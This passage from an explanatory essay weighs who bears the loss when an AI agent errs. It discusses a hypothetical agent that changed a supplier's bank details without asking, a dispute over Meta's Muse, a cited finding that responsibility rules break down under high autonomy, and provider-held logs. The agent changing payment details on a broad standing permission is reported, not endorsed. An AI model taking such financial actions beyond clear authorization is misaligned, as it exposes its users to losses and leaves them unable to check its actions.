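Even a complete record may not settle who should bear the loss. The owner gave a broad instruction in March and a standing permission that named the supplier but not the account. The provider built an agent that could change bank details without asking. If the office manager had approved the change from an approval card that explained it poorly, she and the provider could each blame the other.

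Users and companies already disagree in this way about Muse. Engadget described one such dispute, over Jason Aten's text messages. A dated record of the screen Aten saw and what he clicked could settle what he agreed to, but not whether Meta should have designed the screen differently.

Shah and Kathrotia separate finding the technical cause from assigning legal or organisational responsibility. They cite a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents. It found that no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once when the team's combined autonomy is high enough and its members keep influencing one another. According to the analysis, limiting autonomy can remove that conflict, but better logs don't. At accounts@, requiring the office manager's phone call would also make it clearer who was responsible for the change.

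If only the provider holds the log, a customer who blames the provider for a problem has to get her evidence from that same company. She could avoid this by regularly copying the log to her own storage, but not every product allows that. Claude Tag's transcripts aren't included in a firm's data exports. Only Enterprise customers can retrieve them through a separate compliance interface, which they have to turn on first.
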